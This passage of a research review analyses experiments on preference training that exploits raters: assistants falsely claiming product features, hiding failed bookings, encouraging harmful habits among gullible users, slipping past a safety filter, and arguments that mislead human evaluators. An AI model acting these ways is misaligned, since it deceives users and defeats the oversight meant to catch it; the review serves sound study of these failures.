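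They then measured two things. One was the shopper's satisfaction, on a five-point scale that they converted to run from −1 to 1. The other was the true utility of the shopper's choice:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the shopper buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product fails the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

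In one test conversation, two televisions had 8K resolution and cost \$1,438 and \$1,860. A third cost \$1,010, but the table didn't list its resolution. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told the shopper that the third television had 8K resolution and recommended it, and the shopper bought it. Buying the \$1,438 television would have given the shopper a utility of 1, and buying the \$1,860 one would have given about 0.77.

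### PPO and DPO on the same comparisons

Liang and colleagues trained assistants with DPO and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They describe PPO as online and DPO as offline. But PPO got its scores from a reward model fitted to the stored comparisons, and they describe no new shopper judgments during training. The experiment therefore compares DPO on fixed data (arrangement A) with on-policy sampling against a frozen reward model (arrangement B). These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

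| Method | When the shopper gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 | 1.46 |
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

With immediate feedback, PPO's true utility was 0.20 lower than DPO's (p = 1.1×10⁻⁴), and its difference between satisfaction and utility was 0.22 larger (p = 6.7×10⁻⁵). Both methods started from the same model, so the starting values cancel and PPO's approval gap was also 0.22 larger. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so at least 51% of DPO's shoppers and 71% of PPO's must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The difference between satisfaction and utility was also larger for PPO than for SimPO, which is an offline method like DPO.

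This is good evidence that training can exploit a rater more heavily without collecting new labels from the rater. It does not show whether new labels would make the problem worse, because neither method used them.

Even as a comparison of A and B, the experiment has weaknesses. Liang and colleagues don't match the two methods on KL divergence, so PPO may simply have moved further from the starting model. The p-values presumably reflect variation between test conversations, but results might vary more between repeated training runs. Satisfaction was close to its maximum under both methods, so almost all of the extra gap comes from worse purchases. The scale has too little room above those scores to show whether PPO's additional false claims pleased shoppers more.

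A follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested Llama-3-8B before and after training on immediate feedback. It varied the table's information on whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted. When the table omitted this information, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% after training. When the table showed that the product lacked it, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same products suggested that training had mainly changed what it reported, and had affected its ability to read the table much less.

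False claims were therefore common before preference training began, and a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would have contained many. A false claim also pleases the shopper by itself, so the shopping task would be a poor test of whether fresh labels help, even if someone added them.

### Rating the advice after seeing the outcome

In the other version of the experiment, the shopper learned whether the product met the requirement before comparing the two shops. Utility rose by 0.69 under DPO and by 0.89 under PPO. Changing what the rater knew therefore had three to four times the effect of changing the training method. Satisfaction fell, perhaps partly because shoppers who have seen the outcome give harsher ratings, but the utility figures don't depend on ratings.

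PPO and DPO also reached the same utility, 0.18, when the shopper knew the outcome. This suggests that PPO's lower utility under immediate feedback came mostly from the shopper's mistakes rather than a general weakness of PPO.

Liang and colleagues explain the improvement by comparing two predictions. A shopper who rates the advice immediately has to imagine how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that belief. A simulated outcome comes from a separate model of the world, which doesn't take the chatbot's claims into account. If $s$ is the true state of the products, the shopper's bias is roughly

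$$b \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{shopper's belief}}[U(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{world model}}[U(s)].$$

With immediate feedback, the assistant can earn approval by raising the first term, whereas with hindsight it has to improve the outcome. The world model can make mistakes, but the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence them. When Liang and colleagues used the small assistant model itself to simulate outcomes, PPO's utility was still positive, at 0.12.

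Some exploits still work with hindsight, because the shopper learns only about the product they bought. In one conversation, the shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant recommended a suitable one at \$950, saying it was the only option, and didn't mention another suitable one at \$770. The shopper couldn't see the prices of the other products and couldn't learn from the purchase that a cheaper one would have been suitable. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which shows the shopper all the information about the products.

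### Repeated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, collected new simulated feedback throughout training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and repeated these steps:

1. The latest model talked to simulated users in new situations, usually 160 per environment.
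2. Another language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The researchers trained the model on these examples with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which works like DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad.

This is arrangement C with simulated people. It has no separate reward model, because the simulated user takes little enough compute to rate every conversation directly.

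The experiments used four kinds of conversation:

| Environment | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit, such as gambling | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot can see the error | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to avoid the subject |
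| A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The good mood of users who went ahead | To leave out the risks and encourage the user |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the starting model behaved well in nearly all conversations and the method only samples answers and reinforces the ones that users like, with no special way of looking for new tactics.

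Selecting so few conversations helps explain the speed. A tactic that the model uses in 1% of conversations will appear once or twice among 160. If users love it, those conversations will be among the ten that count as thumbs-up, so the tactic will make up 10% or 20% of the good examples. The next version of the model should use it more often, and some of its answers will take it a little further. Adaptive questioning should therefore build an exploit in stages.

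The experiment doesn't test that explanation, because Williams and colleagues didn't run a version with a single round or with fixed data. They tried a different training algorithm, which gave similar results more slowly and less reliably, but it also collected new feedback in every round. A suitable control would collect the same total number of conversations from the starting model and train only on those. The result would probably differ between environments. The starting model already agreed with users about politics quite often, so a fixed dataset would contain many examples of that exploit, but probably far fewer false claims about bookings.

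### When only a few users are easy to manipulate

Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users of a therapy chatbot into two groups, because not every user wants encouragement for a harmful habit. "Gameable" users rated such encouragement highly, while the others rated advice against the habit highly. The model could see notes about each user's character, and the notes for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

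Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a test with equal numbers of both groups, it learned to target gameable users even faster when the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour than when they mentioned gullibility. When nothing in the opening message or the notes distinguished the groups, the model used replies during the conversation to tell the groups apart. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

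This would barely show in the average approval gap. If training widens the gap by one point among 2% of users and leaves it unchanged for the rest, the average rises by only 0.02. Researchers would need to measure the gap separately for different kinds of user, and they might not know in advance which differences matter.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about who will judge an answer. It can learn only tactics that work on raters on average. This protection is weaker when raters write their own prompts or converse with the model themselves, because their messages can reveal something about them.

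### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety-training examples into every round. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. In the therapy conversations, it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which measured sycophancy and toxic language, without making the model much safer with the simulated users. These tests often failed to detect the harmful behaviour even without the extra safety data. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the starting model's.

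They also used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that turned the rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter often let this through, although its instructions stated that users couldn't see errors and that hiding an error was deceptive. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful after training on the remaining borderline ones.

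The filter is in effect a second rater with weaknesses, and repeated training produced behaviour that passed the filter and satisfied the user. A filter applied to fixed data would screen only the answers already in the dataset, whereas here each new version of the model produced answers shaped by what the filter had let through before.

### A small bias in a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset may need very few examples to reveal a rater's weakness. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this with formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed every example with bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of comparisons in which GPT-4 had scored the answers. They then added a small number of pairs that differed only in formatting, always marking the formatted answer as better, and fitted reward models to the mixture.

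A few hundred biased comparisons were enough to give the reward model a strong bias. Without them, it preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when biased pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. For bold text, the preference rose from 57.5% to 61% and then 88%.

Real data would usually need more examples to have the same effect. The added pairs differed only in formatting and all favoured the same side, and Zhang and colleagues had removed the ordinary examples that might have contradicted them. Human raters are less consistent, and the answers they compare differ in many ways at once. Still, the experiment shows that a weakness can have a large effect on the reward model even when it is rare in fixed data and no one asks the raters follow-up questions.

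### One round or three, with the same number of labels

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much different training methods exploit the bias. They added biased pairs to the data, 0.7% for bold text and 1.4% for lists, and used the resulting reward model to label answers from a Llama-3-8B model that rarely used bold text. In "offline" DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the answers the reward model rated best and worst for each prompt became a training pair. Iterative DPO split the same prompts across three rounds, with new answers in each. Both methods used the same number of reward model judgments.

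| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Iterative DPO made bold text about six times as common as offline DPO did. The extra use appeared in later rounds. After the first round, the iterative model had trained on only 20,000 pairs but already used formatting about as much as the offline model, which had trained on all 60,000. More answers from the starting model seem to have added little to the bias, while answers from newer models increased it.

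The reward model never changed, so for a developer this experiment is an example of arrangement B. But the reward model can also be treated as a simulated rater with a known weakness, in which case offline DPO corresponds to arrangement A and iterative DPO to arrangement C. Under this interpretation, the experiment comes closer than the others to a fair test of adaptive questioning.

KL divergence is the main problem with the comparison. Zhang and colleagues replaced DPO's reference model with the latest model at the start of each round. If each round reached the exact optimum for the same reward, the result after three rounds would be

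$$\pi_3 \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}\, e^{r/\beta}\, e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{3r/\beta}.$$

This is the same as a single round with one third of the penalty. Three rounds would therefore amplify the bias even if the model learned nothing new from the refreshed answers.

The effect is large enough to account for the result. Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12. Three such rounds would raise its share from 0.4% to about 86%, well above the 27% that Zhang and colleagues observed. Keeping the original model as the reference in every round, or comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence, would show how much of the increase comes from adaptivity. The PPO result has a similar problem, because PPO started with a KL penalty a tenth as strong as DPO's.

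Quality is difficult to measure here too, because GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval and is biased towards bold text and lists, while the benchmark's correction covers only length. Iterative DPO used more formatting than offline DPO, and its AlpacaEval win rate was almost 12 points higher. On tasks with correct answers, the two methods performed almost equally. Iterative DPO was 1.1 points better on GSM8K, 0.7 points worse on harder mathematics and 0.6 points worse on programming. This suggests that some of the AlpacaEval gain came from formatting, although these tasks measure different skills from general chat.

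### How closely simulated users resemble people

People and language models have some weaknesses in common. In votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones. In a large set of comparisons that GPT-4 judged, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both people and GPT-4 prefer bold text, lists and longer answers, but that GPT-4's preferences are usually stronger. GPT-4 also favours emojis and links, which people don't especially favour. A model trained to get high ratings from GPT-4 might therefore learn to add emojis, and this would count as a successful exploit in a simulation even though it wouldn't work on people.

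Liang and colleagues compared their simulated shopper with people in ten situations from the shopping task, each judged by thirty people. The simulated shopper preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten situations and made the same choice about buying in 95% of cases. These results are encouraging, but ten situations are few. A simulated shopper that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

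The situations also came from the training data. The simulated shopper's agreement with people in those situations doesn't guarantee that they would agree on the answers a model gives after training, when the model has had many chances to find the shopper's quirks. Researchers would need to compare the simulated shopper with people again, using the trained model's answers.

A separate experiment with 200 people came closer to this. Each person used a shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues had trained with DPO on either immediate or hindsight feedback. (They didn't test the PPO assistants on people.) People who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback had an average utility of −0.16, compared with 0.43 for the other group, and 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23%. So the false claims misled people as well as the simulated shopper.

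People, however, rated the assistant trained on immediate feedback much lower than the simulated shopper did. They gave it an average of 3.74 out of 5 before learning the outcome, while the simulated shopper's rating of 0.95 is equivalent to 4.9. The two figures come from different base models, so they aren't strictly comparable. But people also gave the more honest assistant 3.69, so false claims barely raised their ratings. If real shoppers had supplied the training comparisons, they might have rewarded false claims much less than the simulated shopper did, and training might have produced fewer of them.

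The simulated users in the study by Williams and colleagues are less realistic, because their instructions specified what they would reward. One kind of gameable user, for example, "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The booking tool always failed, and the assistant's instructions included a note that users wouldn't know about an error unless it told them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is unrealistic, but argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real users give feedback of this kind. The experiments are good evidence that repeated training can find an existing weakness, but we can't infer much from them about how common such weaknesses are.

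Using a language model to measure harm adds another source of error. In the follow-up to the shopping study, Liang and colleagues compared how an AI judge and people identified misleading language, such as vague claims and true statements that give a false impression. The judge gave the majority's answer 70% to 90% of the time, and every time when at least 80% of people agreed. But people often disagreed about these examples, so the study had no clear standard for checking the judge on subtle cases. Product features avoid this problem because the researchers have the correct answers.

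Simulated users also don't learn from experience. Each one starts a new conversation with the same level of trust, no matter how many shoppers the assistant has already misled. A real customer who has returned one television may check the specifications of the next, so an exploit that works for many simulated rounds might stop working on people, especially if they see the outcome after giving their rating.

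## Experiments with human raters

A simulated rater has only the weaknesses that come from its design and training, so researchers need experiments with people to find out which human weaknesses training exploits. But human labels are expensive, so researchers who use them can seldom afford to repeat a training run.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues compared fresh and fixed human labels. They trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two were style tasks, in which the model continued a passage from a book either happily or with vivid description. The other two were summarizing Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters from Scale AI, a labelling company, saw four answers at a time and picked the best.

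### The label schedule

The language model wrote two million practice answers during training. Before the $n$-th of these, the researchers wanted to have collected

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right]$$

labels, where $N_0$ is the number collected before training and $N$ is the total. Labels come in quickly at first and more slowly later, so three-quarters of those due during training arrive in the first half. If the raters fell behind, training paused. The researchers fitted a reward model before training and retrained it 19 times, at equal intervals in the number of labels. Each time they started again from the original GPT-2 and used every label collected so far.

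Setting $N_0 = N$ gives the fixed version (arrangement B), in which raters see only the original model's answers and the reward model never changes. The fresh version is arrangement C, with many more updates than the four rounds in the gold-judge experiment by Wolf and colleagues.

Both versions used the same number of labels. On the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also adjusted the KL penalty during training to hold the KL divergence at a chosen value, so those comparisons meet both conditions for a fair test. On the summary tasks, they fixed the penalty. They mention that models trained with the same penalty sometimes ended up at quite different KL divergences, so these comparisons are less well controlled.

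### A tie on style and a difference on summaries

With 5,000 labels, the two versions tied on style. Raters preferred the fresh-label model's answer 50% of the time for happy passages and 52% for descriptive ones. The model had probably already learned nearly everything it needed from the fixed labels, since training on 20,000 of them gave it a win rate of only 52% or 53% against the 5,000-label model. A cheerful sentence is easy to recognise, and the original GPT-2 must have written plenty of them, so theory predicts little benefit from collecting fresh labels here.

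The summary tasks used 60,000 labels and gave a different result. For each comparison, three raters judged summaries of 1,024 posts or articles, and the majority decided.

| Comparison (win rate of the first) | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels against fixed labels | 64% | 65% |
| Fresh labels against the original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Fresh labels against human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
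| Fresh labels against the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| The text's first three sentences against human-written summaries | 97% | 89% |

The paper's introduction says raters preferred the fresh-label model to the fixed-label model on Reddit posts 71% of the time, instead of 64%, and doesn't explain the difference. Both figures show a clear preference for the fresh-label model.

It is hard to know whether raters would again prefer the model trained on fresh labels if the training were repeated. With 1,024 summaries, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the choice of posts can't explain a 64% win rate. But each version was trained only once, and training runs vary a lot. The 60,000-label model won only 40% of comparisons with a 30,000-label model on Reddit posts, and 47% with a 15,000-label model on news. More labels shouldn't make a model worse, so chance in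 training can probably shift a win rate by 10 points or more. The advantage of fresh labels is only a little larger than that, although it appeared on both datasets.

The researchers also compared the models using ROUGE, an automatic score for how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. On news, the fresh-label model averaged 28.7 and the fixed-label model 25.6, though Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap may be "largely noise". On Reddit posts the scores were almost equal, at 11.2 and 11.1. ROUGE is a crude check, because copying the first three sentences of a news article scores 31.6, more than either model.

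### Copying

In this earlier OpenAI project, the summaries consisted largely of copied sentences. The fresh-label model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, although nothing in its design encouraged this. It copied selectively. Its summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi". The original GPT-2 also skipped greetings, so the model may not have learned to do this from its further training.

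Ziegler and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They told raters to penalise information that wasn't in the text but didn't mention copying. The original model copied occasionally and was accurate when it did, so raters rewarded copying. The researchers also checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, counting a summary as accurate if the text supported all of its statements. The fresh-label model had improved in at least this important way, with 26 of 30 summaries accurate on Reddit posts and 29 on news, compared with 6 on each for the original model.

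The second explanation is that raters mainly checked whether each sentence appeared in the text, which is quick to do, and the model exploited this shortcut. This would help explain why they preferred copied sentences even to summaries written by people. An untrained rule that copied the first three sentences did as well as the trained model against human-written summaries, and slightly better than the model in direct comparisons.

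Raters were right to reject some of the human-written summaries. One Reddit user, for example, had summarized a long post about a favourite musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Raters may also have been right to prefer copying for news articles. In their later project, Stiennon and colleagues looked at news articles themselves and generally agreed with raters that the first three sentences were better than the dataset's human-written summaries. For Reddit posts, the later project's raters judged simple copying to be poor. The researchers had filtered out very short and low-quality Reddit summaries, which made copying look worse by comparison, but the exploit explanation still seems more convincing for Reddit posts than for news.

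Fresh labels may have made the copying worse, but the paper's text, tables and sample summaries give no copying rate for the fixed-label model. The paper reports only that this model "often provides inaccurate summaries". Copied sentences are usually accurate, so the fixed-label model presumably copied less. If so, fresh labels increased both copying and accuracy, and we can't tell how much of the raters' preference for the result came from each. A copying rate and the same accuracy check for the fixed-label model would have helped a great deal.

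Adaptive questioning probably wasn't needed to find the copying habit, because the original model already copied sometimes and a single copied sentence can reassure a rater.

The starting model also affected how much the trained model copied. In another run, Ziegler and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to imitate human-written summaries, then fine-tuned it with 60,000 preference labels. That model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news. Raters preferred the model that copied heavily in 80% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 74% on news, so copying would have earned more approval, but training moved this model much less toward copying.

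### How the schedule affects the raters

In the theory and simulations, the raters' weaknesses do not depend on when researchers ask for labels, but in practice a fast schedule can make raters less reliable.

Scale AI checked its raters by mixing in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed. The answers shown in those questions came from the original GPT-2. Raters couldn't tell them from ordinary questions at first, but they could once training had changed the model's answers. A careless rater could then, in principle, answer the test questions carefully and rush the others. By the time Scale AI identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues write that they often discovered drops in quality only after a run had finished, and "failed to detect and penalize" the raters' reliance on copying.

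Time pressure doesn't automatically bias the comparison between fresh and fixed labels, because both were collected under the same pressure. But developers can normally take longer to check fixed data, so the experiment may have missed this practical advantage.

The raters may also have shared a shortcut that the researchers didn't use. This could explain why, according to the paper's appendix, two raters choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post agreed 46% of the time, while a rater and a researcher agreed 38% of the time. But the evidence is weak, because the 38% figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points and the main text gives 46% for agreement between raters and researchers.

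Collecting fresh labels also made the system harder to run. The software had to collect labels, retrain the reward model and train the language model at the same time. A bug in any part could stop everything, and the parts were hard to test separately. In one run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured whatever raters disliked while keeping the text fluent. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop a run that is going wrong.

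For these reasons, Ziegler and colleagues recommend collecting labels in large batches and freezing the reward model between batches. This is still arrangement C, but with fewer rounds and more time to check the raters' work.

### What changed in the next project

Besides moving to batches, Stiennon and colleagues changed how they supervised their raters. Several of the changes made shortcuts less attractive:

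- They paid raters by the hour, however many comparisons they finished.
- Before seeing the original post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed vague wording.
- New raters compared their choices with the researchers' and read explanations of the differences.
- Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so that researchers could see who disagreed with whom.
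- Raters could ask about difficult cases in a chat room, and sometimes on video calls.
- The instructions gave more weight to capturing the essence of the post than to accuracy.

The new model's summaries were no longer mostly copied text, but we can't tell which change was responsible. Stiennon and colleagues also began with a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, and that step alone had greatly reduced copying in the earlier project.

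Their data suggest that labels on a trained model's answers contain less information. Researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing a summary from the starting model with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained model. Fresh labels often come from the second kind of comparison. They can still be more useful because they concern the answers the model now gives, but the extra noise offsets some of that advantage.

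Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of models against a frozen reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked raters to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, approval rose at first and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. The most heavily trained models had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, and raters readily rejected the resulting summaries.

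A test on small edits that people had made to improve summaries revealed one of the reward model's mistakes. When an edit made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model did so only 63% of the time. Across all edits, the rates were almost equal, at 84% for the evaluators and 83% for the model. This reward model therefore favoured length more than people did, which is the situation in which fresh labels can narrow the approval gap.

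### Anthropic's equal-size comparison

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested fresh labels on a much larger model, with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's assistant about anything they liked. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers collected three sets of comparisons on helpfulness:

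| Dataset | Who wrote the replies | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model, with a reward model picking the best of usually 16 replies | 52,000 |
| Online | A series of models trained with RLHF, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 |

Each week, they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and a new assistant, instead of continuing to train the old assistant. Training tends to make a model's answers less varied, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the assistant at once.

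Crowdworkers preferred the final online model to earlier models, but it had also been trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. Using identical settings, they trained one assistant on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on the same total number, with about 15,000 from each of the three datasets. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant.

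This is good evidence that labels on newer answers can be more useful than the same number of labels on the starting model's answers, with human as well as simulated judges. Like the gold-judge experiment by Wolf and colleagues, it doesn't show that adaptivity makes better use of a fixed total number of labels, because the models that wrote the newer answers had depended on tens of thousands of other comparisons.

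The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the weekly updates from that of rejection sampling. Each supplied a third of the second assistant's data, and either could account for most of the improvement.

The raters may have changed as well. Bai and colleagues say that the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which could complicate judging the online method. The base comparisons were collected first, so the second assistant may have had better raters as well as newer answers. But Bai and colleagues also say that experienced crowdworkers may have drifted towards more unusual conversations.

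These crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, although the instructions said that "lying isn't helpful" and clicking a link would have exposed the problem. Bai and colleagues hadn't expected much fact-checking. They chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing rather than the accuracy of their choices, and found that the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

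Bai and colleagues don't report how often the assistant invented links under fixed and fresh labels, which would have been very informative because invented links are a textbook way to exploit raters. They found that RLHF improved the assistant's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common false beliefs, but they ran that test on models trained without the weekly online data. Even without that data, the reward model had learned to favour impressive answers. In each of its three most confident mistakes on a small set of test questions, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance.

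### Why a preference can't reveal its own cause

In both comparisons, raters similar to those who trained the models also judged the results. If a model learns what fools these raters, they will prefer it for that as well as for any real improvement. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that the model has learned to satisfy the raters, but not that the raters reward the right things.

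Suppose approval is the sum of quality $q$ and shared rater bias $b$, as in the earlier theory. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 64% win rate means that one model's summaries lead in approval by about $\ln(0.64/0.36) \approx 0.58$. At least three explanations fit:

| Lead in quality | Lead from rater bias | Total lead in approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| −0.42 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

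In the last case, the preferred summaries are worse. More ratings from the same kind of raters would make the total more precise but wouldn't help separate its two parts. Separating them requires a second measurement that doesn't share the raters' weaknesses, such as an answer key, a test of the code or a much more careful reader.

### People misled without fresh labels

Wen and colleagues had this second measurement. Training raised people's approval in all three of their set-ups, while correctness barely changed. Their data on individual judgments show how this happened.

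The question-answering task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. They could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. Ten students with experience programming in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

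A false approval occurs when an evaluator accepts a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues measured false approvals on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

| Task and source of the reward | False approvals before training | After training | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
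| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The evaluators seem to have tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more errors after training, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

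The untrained model's errors were often easy to spot, for example because its argument supported first one answer and then the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test a student wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, but the student could easily find its mistake.

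No one collected human labels during training. One reward model for the questions was trained on judgments from an earlier study, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. No large set of human judgments of programs existed, so Wen and colleagues ran a pilot study of how their evaluators checked code. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

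Training therefore misled people without questioning them adaptively, just as PPO had misled the simulated shoppers. In the question-answering task, it misled different people from those whose judgments had trained the reward models. This transfer attack presumably worked because different people share many of the same weaknesses.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and repeated the human evaluation on 160 questions. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less than before. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the imperfect rewards must have contributed.

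Fresh labels might have made the problem worse, but the experiments didn't test them. After training, evaluators still rejected about a third of the wrong answers to questions and about half of the wrong programs. New labels would have trained the reward model to detect the signs that revealed these errors. Training against it could then have made the next version of the model more accurate or its mistakes harder to detect, depending on which was easier.

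### Criticism and a failed replication

The model had no good way to answer most of the questions correctly. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as insufficient. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage, so they couldn't check the argument against it.

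Under these conditions, training can improve little besides persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the Chatbot Arena reward, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that had room for them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with around 50% throughout the original experiment. In a third run, they kept the newer model but removed the full passages. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the passages were clearly important. However, with the original code accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, and in this run it didn't, so they acknowledge that some of the difference may come from their other changes.

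The criticism is weaker for the programming task. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on this task.

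In a reply included in the LessWrong version, the original researchers say that cutting long texts is common in RLHF software, and that developers without the computing power of the largest companies may have to do it. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model in the first set-up, to imitate a rater with no time to read a long text. That is a reasonable way to study weak supervision, but their original paper presented the experiment as ordinary RLHF and didn't mention either restriction. The size of the effect on questions is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a model has the information it needs.

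The main finding for fixed data holds despite this criticism. People approved more wrong answers after training, and the training used no new labels from them. Like the comparison with classifiers, the corrected experiment suggests that training is less likely to exploit the raters when a model can easily earn approval by improving its answers.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly gives fewer wrong answers that could mislead people, but the remaining ones could still be more convincing than before.

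## Deployed systems trained on live user reactions

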